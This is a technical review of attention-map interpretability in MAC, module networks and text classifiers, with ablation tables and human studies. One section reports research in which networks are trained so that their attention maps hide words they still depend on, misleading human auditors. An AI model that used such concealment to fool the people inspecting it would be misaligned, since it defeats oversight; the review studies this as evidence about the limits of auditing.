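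Hudson and Manning report that most of MAC's mistakes on CLEVR are counts that are off by one or involve partly hidden objects. They also noticed that heavy occlusion can make the network undercount slightly, and suggest that it may do a kind of "continuous" counting. No experiment shows that MAC counts this way, but it would fit the errors. If it does, a viewer would see a few bright cubes on the attention map while part of the count lay in the faint weights around them.

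All these maps are selected examples. Hudson and Manning don't report how often the maps follow the right objects, or what they look like when the answer is wrong. They show only the last step's maps for questions that people wrote about CLEVR scenes, such as ones about the object farthest to the front. An accurate network is likely to attend to the object it is asked about by the last step, whatever it did in earlier steps.

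The maps for which Hudson and Manning give a network length come from networks of three, four or six steps, whereas the 98.9% accuracy comes from a network with 12. They explain the choice in their guide to the code, where they recommend four to eight cells for visualisation because longer networks learn "more effective ways to approach the task" that tend to be less interpretable. All of these networks separate control from memory in the same way, so the separation may help, but by the designers' own account it isn't enough to make the maps readable.

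### What the ablations measure

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a network, retrain the network and compare its results with the original's. Hudson and Manning did this for the control unit and for the separation of control from memory, once with all of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training questions and once with a random 10% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

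| Network | Trained on all of CLEVR | Trained on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.9 | 84.5 |
| One state for both control and memory | 93.9 | 64.7 |
| Whole question vector as the control state | 80.7 | 65.0 |
| No word attention | 95.3 | 63.2 |
| Attention over plain word vectors | 98.3 | 61.4 |

In the network with one state, a single vector takes in information from both the question and the image. This network makes more than five times as many errors as MAC on the full training set and learns more slowly. Using the whole question vector as the control state gives every step the same instruction, and this does the most damage on the full set. The network without word attention still has a recurrent control state, but that state can be any vector instead of an average of the question's words. It takes about six times as long to train.

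These results are good evidence that the design helps the network learn, especially from limited data. Hudson and Manning attribute this to each cell having to learn the meaning of only one or a few words at a time, rather than the whole question. That is plausible, and if correct, the steps should be simpler and perhaps easier to read. But the scores would look the same if the restrictions merely left the network with fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Hudson and Manning call word attention a form of regularisation, the usual term for restrictions that serve this purpose.

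The drops of about 20 points on the 10% training set are also less specific to separating control from memory than they look, because accuracy on so little data is evidently sensitive to many choices, including some unrelated to that separation. Among the variants with a gate, changing the gate's starting bias from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy on the 10% set from 84.9% to 68.5%, but raises accuracy on the full set from 98.7% to 99.4%. Giving each step its own weights, instead of sharing weights across steps, lowers accuracy on the 10% set to 67.5%.

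More importantly, none of these numbers measures whether a person can tell what a step did. Accuracy can rise while readability falls. Longer networks are more accurate but have less readable maps, and adding the gate raises accuracy on the full set to 99.4% but gives the question another way to affect the memory.

The conflict is clearest in the last row of the table. If the network attends to plain word vectors, a weight on "cube" refers only to that word, without the ambiguity that context introduces. This lowers accuracy by just 0.6 percentage points with the full training set, but by 23 points with 10% of the data. Hudson and Manning kept the contextual vectors, which was a reasonable choice for accuracy.

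The network with one state would have allowed a much more direct test. Since it also attends to the question and the image at every step, it should produce the same two kinds of maps as MAC. Hudson and Manning could have tested whether the separation improves the maps by showing people maps from both networks, or by measuring how often each followed the right objects, but they compared only accuracy and learning speed. The ablations therefore do not show whether a network without the separation would be harder to inspect.

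### Stories and photographs

A second case is the version of MAC that Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues built for short stories. They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks that researchers at Facebook created in 2015, and reported an overall accuracy of 92%. They write that "the control/memory separation improves model interpretability", but their version partly removes that separation, because its control unit also receives the previous memory state. The network did much worse without this input.

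Some of the distributions-only argument still holds after this change. The control state is still an average of question words, and the retrieved vector is still an average of vectors from the story. But the network now combines the memory and the question in one vector before it computes the word map. An odd word map might therefore come from an error in reading the story two steps earlier, as well as from a misreading of the question.

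Their evidence for interpretability again consists of examples. For "What is Daniel carrying?", the network attends to the word "what" and finds the football and the milk in the story at different steps. One of their ablations examined the attention maps as well as the accuracy. They removed the part of the read unit that lets each step consult the story directly, independently of the previous result, and kept the separate control and memory states. In the example they show, this network still answered correctly, but they describe how it extracted the answer as "relatively opaque". One example can't establish much, but it suggests that readable maps also depend on the design of the read unit.

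Selvakumar and colleagues say the goal of an interpretable system is to answer "why?", and that their network doesn't do so directly, although a person can follow its attention from step to step. They also found that two steps worked best on bAbI. Accuracy ranged from 100% on basic deduction to 33% on finding a path between places, and good attention maps for a deduction question are weak evidence about a task on which the network usually fails.

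People have interpreted later networks in the same way. *REXUP* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a network whose "reason", "extract" and "update" gates closely follow MAC's control, read and write units. It answers questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs (Hudson and Manning, 2019). One part reads from objects detected in the photograph, and another from a scene graph, which lists the objects with their properties and relations. The part that reads from detected objects mixes the question and the image more thoroughly than MAC does, but only while scoring the objects. It still retrieves an average of the object vectors, so apart from a gate, the question again reaches the memory only through attention weights.

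Luo and colleagues use selected maps to interpret the steps. In one example, the network gives high weights to a man's hand and head at the first step, and then to the word "wearing" and his shirt and trousers. They take this as a sign that the network identifies the important words and the relevant objects. They also use the maps to defend answers that are wrong according to the dataset. When the network answered "wetsuit" where the dataset has "shoe", its weights were on the wetsuit, and Luo and colleagues argue that both answers fit the picture.

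REXUP's test of network length makes the step-by-step reading less convincing. Using scene graphs that came with the dataset, the network answered 92.75% of the validation questions correctly with four cells and 90.97% with one, although more than 85% of GQA's questions involve two or three reasoning steps by the dataset's own count. The four-cell network might still use all its steps, since it was trained separately from the one-cell version. But this kind of network evidently doesn't need a sequence of steps to answer most of these questions, so a sensible sequence of maps is weak evidence that the answer depended on the sequence.

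## The case that attention weights do not explain the computation

In 2019, several research groups tested whether a network's answer depends on the attention weights that people read off it. They mostly used small text classifiers, which are now outdated as language technology but resemble MAC. Both date from the same period and have a recurrent encoder, soft attention, and an output layer that works from weighted averages. Much of the sceptics' evidence is therefore relevant to MAC, although MAC's sequence of attention maps complicates the comparison.

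### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Their main network read a text with a two-way LSTM, averaged the contextual word vectors using softmax weights, and passed the average to an output layer. They trained it separately on a dozen tasks, including judging film reviews, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles and about bAbI stories that require one, two or three facts. For comparison, they trained networks that encode each word on its own.

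"Attention is not Explanation" measures a word's importance by deleting it and recording how much the output changes. It also computes gradients, which indicate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each word if the attention weights stayed fixed. It compares the ranking of words by importance with their ranking by attention weight using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

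| Task | Deletion, recurrent encoder | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, each word encoded alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The agreement is weak with a recurrent encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the encoder can put information about any word into any vector, while the map still labels each vector with a single word. The bAbI figures need some caution, since the recurrent network correctly answered only 48% of the two-fact questions and 62% of the three-fact questions. Rank correlation also counts every word, so many irrelevant words can lower it. But that would affect both kinds of encoder, and the correlation was much higher for networks that encode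 each word alone.

To test the other condition, they randomly shuffled the attention weights of a trained network. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but shuffling the weights typically changed its output by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction, so a person who saw only those weights would have attributed the prediction to a different word. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was patients whom the network judged to have diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to determine the prediction in those cases.

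### Could the network have produced those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. They object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights of a trained network one text at a time, which disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them. Nobody had shown that a single trained network would produce these alternative weights across a whole dataset. They also point out that a set of attention weights may be one explanation among several. A classifier with two possible answers reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, so many different sets of weights are bound to give the same result.

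Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks that gave every word the same weight. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news tasks. They dropped the news tasks from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

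Next, they trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. On all four remaining tasks, an adversary kept roughly the original F1 score while its attention weights differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. But for a given change in the predictions, the weights could usually change much less than Jain and Wallace had suggested with their text-by-text search.

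They also gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
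| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights improved performance on every task, while the adversary's weights usually hurt it. The diabetes comparison is not quite fair, because the adversary that supplied those weights had an F1 score of only 0.690. The table is still good evidence that learned weights are not arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a different network's success with the weights doesn't establish how the original network used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, writing that the adversaries should "provide pause" to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

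### Removing the vectors with the most weight

A more modest claim is that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, even if those vectors also contain information from other words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this claim on networks that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the output layer again.

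Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing one at random, but in the vast majority of cases it did not change the predicted class. This could happen even if the highest weight was on a vector the network was using. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it, so the network can lose one and still give the same answer.

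Their other test is harder to dismiss. They removed vectors in order of weight until the prediction changed, then repeated this in order of gradient. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. So the weights often failed to identify the smallest set of vectors whose removal would change the prediction, or anything close to it. In networks without an encoder, weights did about as well as gradients or better. Predictions also changed after far fewer removals with encoders that mixed only neighbouring words than with recurrent ones, at least when the network attended to words rather than whole sentences.

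Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of inputs, which seems about right. Much of the noise comes from the encoder. Tutek and Šnajder attribute this partly to recurrent encoders producing vectors so alike that different attention maps have nearly the same effect.

### Training a network to hide a word

Low weight on a word might at least be a sign that the network makes little use of it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks for which this is false. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training objective:

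$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when $a$ is zero and grows without limit as $a$ approaches one.

One task was to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. An ordinary recurrent network put 50.3% of its attention weight on words such as "she" and "Mr", and was right 96.4% of the time. With the penalty, that weight fell below 0.01% and accuracy was 96.7%. A network trained on biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised network must still have been using them. In some cases the penalty did reduce accuracy. When the penalised words were a whole film review and the only other text was an irrelevant sentence, the recurrent network's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, while that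 of BERT, a larger language model, stayed above 90%.

Three graduate students looked at attention maps for the biographies. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the penalised network's, and they rated the penalised network's maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00). The sample is tiny, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

In the recurrent network, the information had moved to neighbouring words. On a similar task where pronouns determined the answer, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weight on pronouns to zero, and this network was still right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a network without a recurrent encoder, which had kept a little weight on the pronouns but had lengthened their vectors to compensate. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times as long as the others contributes as much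 as a weight of 0.5 on an ordinary one, and an attention map does not show the lengths.

The penalty trained these networks to hide words. The ordinary network's attention map did reveal gender, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using attention to audit a developer who may want to conceal something than against reading the maps of an honestly trained network.

Training can also push attention towards the right words. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) rewarded a network for attending to the words that people had marked as the reason for a label. On one dataset, a reader checking words from the highest weight down had needed more than eight to reach the one that mattered most to the network. After this training, the reader needed only two or three. On another dataset, people preferred the new attention maps, but the maps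 had become more plausible without becoming faithful. A reader still had to check 17 words to reach the most influential one, and the words ahead of it held 69% of the weight, compared with about 50% for random weights.

### What carries over to MAC

Attention is the only path from the image to the memory in MAC, which is the main structural reason to think its attention maps explain the computation. But the attention maps of Jain and Wallace's classifiers failed as explanations even though attention was also the only path from the text to the output. With a single path, a vector with no weight contributes nothing, but other vectors may still carry the same information.

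Attention weights therefore explain less on the question side of MAC than on the image side. MAC reads the question with the same kind of recurrent encoder as the networks that did badly in these tests. Information about the question also bypasses the attention over words, because each step's prompt and the output unit both use a summary of the whole question. A network trained to keep its attention off the word "cylinder" could probably move that weight to "behind" and lose very little accuracy.

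MAC's trainable image layers combine small patches of regions, which makes its image side closer to Serrano and Smith's encoders that mix only neighbouring words. This is a reason to expect region weights to be more informative than word weights. However, ResNet-101 has already passed the picture through many similar layers, so a region's vector may include information from far beyond its neighbours.

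Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to alternative weights applies to MAC too, since someone who sets a region map by hand is testing weights that the control and memory states did not produce. Even so, some alternatives must exist. The weights on 196 regions sum to one, so 195 of them can vary independently. The probabilities of CLEVR's 28 answers also sum to one, so keeping them fixed imposes only 27 conditions. That leaves at least 168 independent ways to adjust the last region map slightly without affecting the answer. The same calculation for a 179-word film review with two possible labels gives 177, so MAC's larger set of answers does little to rule out alternatives. Finding one alternative map for one question would therefore prove very little. The count does not show how far the map could change without affecting the answer, which would depend on the trained network.

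A better test would be a complete adversary, a second MAC network that answers all of CLEVR as well as the first while attending to different objects. Such a network might be difficult to train, since CLEVR's questions leave fewer shortcuts than film reviews do. CLEVR also seems to need attention more than the news tasks did, since Hudson and Manning's network without word attention was clearly less accurate. But that network could use any vector as its control state, so removing word attention isn't the same as giving every word equal weight.

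Jain and Wallace's correlation test can mislead if applied unchanged to a MAC network, because earlier attention maps help direct later ones. Suppose the network is asked for the colour of the cube behind the cylinder and correctly finds the cylinder first. If all the maps stay fixed, a small change to the cylinder's vector should hardly affect the answer, because it can't change where the network looks next. The cylinder would therefore rank as unimportant by gradient, although the network could not have found the cube without it. A fair test has to let the later maps change, as masking the cylinder in the picture would.

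The sequence of attention weights is also hard for a person to read. Serrano and Smith worry about explanations that require a person to consider hundreds of words at once, and a 12-step MAC network produces 2,352 region weights for each question. Most are tiny, but in Serrano and Smith's classifiers, changing a prediction often required removing many small weights.

### Where, what and why

An attention weight is evidence of where a network took information from, but not of what that information was or why the network attended there.

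In the earlier worked example about the ball left of the cube, the second region map gave the red ball a weight of 0.85, which shows where the network retrieved information from. The retrieved vector contained the ball's shape and place, and in a full-sized network it would also contain the colour. The answer "red" uses only the colour, but the map would be the same if the answer used only the shape. The map also does not show whether the ball stood out because it was a ball, because it was left of the cube, or both.

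Recent research on language models distinguishes where a model attends from what information it uses. Such models are usually transformers, networks with many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the tokens (words or word fragments) in the text. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a paper from 2026, describes attention weights as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use". It examined a model that had been told not to use a particular word but sometimes used it anyway. When the word was otherwise very likely, the average weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over many heads could hide differences between individual heads, but a person could not have told failure from success by looking at these averages.

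Different heads can also attend to the same token but support opposite answers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) studies how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits and support "Yes", while others attend to it when the colour doesn't fit and support "No". A high weight on "banana" alone therefore doesn't show which answer a head supports. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the properties that attract attention can also differ from those that affect the output, so *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) analyses the two separately. In one head, components associated with prepositions, verbs and names largely determined where it attended, while components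 associated with female pronouns and names were among the most important for its output.

Researchers have focused most on why a model attends to a particular position. Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally with the name "Sally". Kamath and colleagues say that pointing to its attention to the earlier "Sally" is "not a useful explanation", because this leaves out what made the model attend there. They describe the vectors at both positions as sums of features, which are patterns that people can label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The attention score before the softmax is a product of the two vectors, so it splits exactly into one contribution for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture.

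They then tested the explanation by changing the features. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where the heads computed their scores, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. In the banana example, replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to the relevant heads redirected their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Attention can clearly drive a model's answer, which the slogan "attention is not explanation" tends to obscure, but establishing this required far more than the attention weights.

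The same attention score can also arise for different reasons. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave language models lists of objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held the jam. An attention head could find the right box by matching the word "jam" or by using the jam's position in the list. Lee and colleagues separated the two by comparing query and key vectors in cases where a property matched with cases where it didn't. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the score remained unexplained, and the method works only for properties researchers think to look for. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the score using components of the network's learned weights.

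The same idea would work on MAC, and its printed formulas make it quite easy. The matrix $W_{I'}$ in the read unit has one part, $N$, that acts on the region's own vector, and another part, $M$, that acts on $I$, the product of the region and the memory. With every bias set to zero, the score of a region is

$$ra_{i,h,w} = W_{ra}(c_i \odot N k_{h,w}) + W_{ra}(c_i \odot M I_{i,h,w})$$

The first term measures how well the region fits the instruction, and the second measures how well it fits given what earlier steps found. In the worked example, the red ball's score of 3.84 consists of 1.95 for being a ball and 1.89 for being left of the remembered cube. The green ball gets the same 1.95 and nothing from the memory. The red ball therefore scores higher only because of the memory, which neither attention map shows.

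This split could help with Hudson and Manning's example of the red cylinder to the left of a green ball. If the network picked out the cylinder because an earlier step had found the ball, the memory term should raise the cylinder's score above those of the other red objects. If the cylinder's own vector already encoded the ball next to it, the first term should raise it instead. The region maps could be identical in both cases. In the published code, extra nonlinear functions would make the split only approximate. The split would also explain a region's score rather than its final weight, which depends on the scores of all the regions. Kamath and colleagues report the same limitation for their own method.

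## The case that steps are readable only if each has a fixed function

Splitting a region's score would explain why a step attended to that region, but not what the step did there. Suppose a MAC network is answering "Are there more cubes than spheres?" and one step's maps highlight the word "cubes" and three cubes in the picture. The step might be locating the cubes, counting them, or fetching them for a later step to compare with the spheres. Every MAC step applies the same formulas, so the maps could look alike in all three cases, and a person has to guess the operation from the highlighted words.

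Hu and colleagues therefore want a network to show the operation too. To test whether named functions make a network easier to understand, they built a module network that resembles MAC in most other respects.

### The Stack Neural Module Network

Earlier module networks chose a single module at each step, and the standard training method can't adjust such a choice gradually. They therefore relied on expert layouts, which give the correct sequence of modules for each training question. Without these layouts, one network's accuracy on CLEVR fell from 83.7% to 69.0%, and another network's training never converged.

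The Stack Neural Module Network (the stack network, for short) makes the choice soft, just as attention does. Its controller is nearly a copy of MAC's control unit. The addition is a second set of weights, with one weight for each module, which it computes from the same vector $cq_i$ that scores the words:

$$g_i = \operatorname{softmax}(\operatorname{MLP}(cq_i))$$

MLP stands for a small network with learned weights. The modules are as follows.

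| Module | Maps it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Find | none | a map of the objects that match the control state |
| Transform | one | a map of objects related to those in the old map, such as those to their left |
| Filter | one | the part of the old map that also matches the control state |
| And, Or | two | the smaller (And) or larger (Or) of the two numbers at each region |
| Scene | none | a map computed from the image alone |
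| Answer | one | scores for the possible answers |
| Compare | two | scores for the possible answers |
| NoOp | none | nothing (it fills unused steps) |

Because of these restrictions, each module's name partly describes what the module does. The And module has no learned weights, so it can only take the smaller number. Find has learned weights, but it receives no map from earlier steps, so it can't build on their results.

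The modules exchange maps through a stack, a memory that returns the most recently added item first. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", Find could attend to "cylinder" and put a map of the cylinder on the stack. Transform, attending to "behind", would replace it with a map of whatever is behind the cylinder. Filter would keep only the cube, and Answer would use that map to produce "brown". For "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", Find would run twice and leave two maps for Compare. MAC might leave that comparison to the output unit, where no map would show it. The stack holds only maps, with one number for each region, whereas MAC's memory is an unlabelled vector.

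Because the choice of module is soft, the network actually runs every module at every step and averages the resulting stacks:

$$A_i = \sum_{m} g_{i,m}\, A_{i,m}$$

Here $A_{i,m}$ is the stack as module $m$ would leave it. The trained network puts over 98% of the weight on one module without expert layouts, and over 99.99% with them. If the weights were spread out, each step would blend finding, comparing and answering, and the module names would mean very little. Forcing the network to use only the top module lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points without expert layouts and just under 2 with them. Their display names only the top module, so it leaves out something that matters for a few questions.

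The controller has no access to the image, so the sequence of modules is a plan determined by the question, like MAC's word maps. A person can tell from the label "Find" which module ran, but not whether it found anything.

### The human study

Hu and colleagues compared the stack network with MAC because MAC was highly accurate and also attended to words and image regions at every step. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 50 cents per example.

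In the first task, people saw the attention at each step and the network's answer, and rated how clearly they could follow what the network was doing. They rated 200 examples from each network as clear (4), mostly clear (3), somewhat unclear (2) or unclear (1). In the second task, the answer was hidden, and people predicted whether the network had got the question right. The examples included 100 successes and 100 failures from each network, so guessing would be right half the time.

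| Network | Average clarity | Correct predictions, with 95% interval | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |
| Stack network, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| Stack network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |

The difference in clarity is too large to be sampling error. With 200 independent ratings per network, the 0.87 gap between MAC and the less clear stack network would be almost six standard errors, even if the ratings varied as much as a four-point scale allows.

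The predictions are much weaker evidence. MAC's interval, 49.6% to 63.4%, includes chance, so the study does not show that MAC's maps helped people predict when it would fail. People did reliably better than chance only with the stack network without expert layouts. That network's lead over MAC was 6 points, with a margin of error of nearly 10, so the study also does not show that its displays are more useful than MAC's for predicting failure.

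The stack network with expert layouts looked clearest but had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to imitate the layouts it was given, and that the displayed layout "may not actually be how it is solving the problem". If so, the expert layouts made the display more plausible but less faithful. However, the 8-point gap in prediction scores between the two versions is within the margin of error. It is safer to conclude that being one point clearer than MAC did not detectably improve people's predictions.

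The comparison was also somewhat unfair to MAC. Hu and colleagues used its default of 12 steps, more than the stack network takes on average, although Hudson and Manning recommend four to eight for visualisation. People also saw module names for the stack network but not for MAC. The difference in clarity may come partly from the shorter display and partly from the familiar word, such as "find", next to each picture, whether or not the word was accurate. Showing people a shorter MAC network, and a stack network with the names hidden, would have separated these effects.

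The two networks probably also failed in different ways. MAC's few errors are mostly slight miscounts, whereas the stack network, which gets 7% of questions wrong without expert layouts, may make some cruder mistakes that are easier to spot. That would raise the stack network's prediction score for reasons unrelated to its modules.

Hu and colleagues see a possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability in these results. This is doubtful as a general rule, because one module network in their own comparison reached 99.1% with expert layouts, slightly above MAC. That network comes from *Transparency by Design* (2018), which also shows that named modules don't automatically produce clean attention maps. Its attention modules at first put small amounts of attention on empty background. The modules that received these maps could ignore the stray patches, so training didn't discourage them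 until the researchers added a penalty on the maps.

### Predicting other visual networks from their maps

Attention maps have also failed to help people predict the behavior of a network other than MAC. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that, like MAC, attended to both words and image regions. They asked 280 people to predict either whether it would answer a question about a photograph correctly or exactly what it would answer. Seeing its attention maps made no significant difference in either task, but practice did. People who received feedback on 50 examples were about 13 percentage points better at predicting success or failure than people who received none, and feedback raised scores for predicting the exact answer from 21% to 51%. People evidently could learn to predict the network by watching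 what it did, and the maps gave them no measurable further help.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) points to a likely reason. People predicted whether a newer network would answer correctly, and they were right 57.2% of the time without attention maps and 56.9% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the region a person would look at. But the network's attention matched human attention about equally well whether its answer was right (an average correlation of 0.32) or wrong (0.31). Asked what kind of truck was in a picture, for example, it attended to the truck but made a mistake in processing that region, answering "pickup" for a dump truck. Adding a second map, which marked regions likely to cause errors, raised people's accuracy to about 60%.

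Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, report a better result. They ran more than 10,000 trials with 90 people in six groups of 15. Every group that saw explanations, including one that saw only attention maps, predicted the network's success more accurately than the group that saw none. The improvement was clear on questions the network got wrong, but could have been due to chance on those it got right. The pooled result includes explanations built partly from human descriptions of the pictures, so it does not test attention alone.

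Maps seem to help most when knowing where a network looked is enough to work out its rule. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes an experiment in which people studied an image classifier's decisions, with or without heatmaps of the important regions, and then predicted its decisions on new images without heatmaps. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of training, people who had seen the best kind of heatmap for this task predicted 84% of its decisions, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. Heatmaps also helped with a classifier of leaves, but not with one that often confused two species of fox. A heatmap can show that a classifier is using the background, but one that highlights the fox doesn't show which feature of the fox made the difference.

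People are also inclined to believe explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When participants compared explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right only about 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. One classifier made up to ten decisions in sequence, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to follow only the last two. MAC's 12 steps, each with two maps, might well overwhelm people too.

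More recent work gives some support to the idea that a display needs a definite role. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) built a network that answers questions about scanned documents and produces two displays. A heatmap marks areas relevant to the question, and a box marks where the answer is. The network then has access only to the part of the page inside the box, so it must read the answer from there.

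When the network's answer was right, the study's 17 participants rated the quality of the box at 6.2 out of 7 and the relevance of the heatmap at only 4.4. They could also use the displays to find the correct answer themselves 88% of the time when the network was right, but only 15% of the time when it was wrong. However, they also had the document, and no comparison group worked without the displays, so these figures don't measure how much the displays helped. Restricting the network to the box made it less accurate. On one collection of documents, it answered 61% of questions exactly right, compared with 80% for an unrestricted network.

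### Named modules that do something else

The box has a fixed function because the network can't read anything outside it. A module's name doesn't guarantee its function, as Subramanian and colleagues found using NLVR2, a dataset in which a network has to judge whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. They gave the network the correct program for each sentence, including the words that each module should attend to, so any mismatch between name and function had to come from the modules themselves. In the basic version, the modules learned only from whether the final judgement was right.

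They call a network module-wise faithful if each of its modules produces the output a person would expect from its name. To measure this, experts annotated 536 examples by drawing boxes around the objects each module should select. For a module labelled find[dogs], they boxed every dog. The network assigns a probability to each box proposed by a separate object detector. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5, and as correct if it overlaps an expert's box closely enough.

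The score is again F1, which here combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. If a picture contains four dogs and the module selects three boxes, two of which match different dogs, these shares are 0.67 and 0.5, and F1 is 0.57. Even a perfect network could average only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

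| Network | Accuracy | Module-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Expressive count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with supervised find and filter | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, also with context removed from the word vectors | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was by far the least faithful. The cause was its count module, which came late in the program and could do the work of earlier modules. For example, the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) should count the black dogs. The expressive version of count took a weighted sum of the visual vectors of all the boxes and passed it through several learned layers, so it could learn to recognise black dogs by itself. Once it did, the final answers were right, so training did not correct find or filter. In one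 example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and count still produced the right number.

A count module that only adds up the probabilities can't compensate this way. It reaches a total of two only if the probabilities from the earlier modules add up to two, so when the total is wrong, training adjusts those modules directly. But simple addition can miscount. Twenty irrelevant boxes with a probability of 5% each add one dog to the total, and two overlapping boxes may count the same dog twice. The third version corrects both problems with fewer than 300 learned numbers, and still has no access to the visual vectors.

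Supervising the intermediate outputs also helps. Subramanian and colleagues first trained the find and filter modules on simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?", with labels for the boxes that each should select. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy. For questions about text, supervision brought the modules' outputs much closer to what people expected and slightly improved the answers. The text experiments also included a module that could extract an answer directly and bypass all the others. Removing it made the remaining modules more faithful but lowered the network's score from 63.5 to 60.8.

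A low F1 score can mean that a module has taken on a different job or that it does its own job badly. Even in the most faithful network, the find module scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the data and hard to see. The scoring also penalises boxes that partly overlap the right object. When Subramanian and colleagues removed this penalty, the lowest score rose from 0.11 to 0.25 and the highest from 0.47 to 0.62, but the large gap remained.

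Jacovi and Goldberg would object to using human answers as the standard for faithfulness. Their objection has less force here because the label find[dogs] implies that the module selects dogs, and comparing its selection with the experts' boxes tests that claim. This comparison doesn't test whether later modules use the selection.

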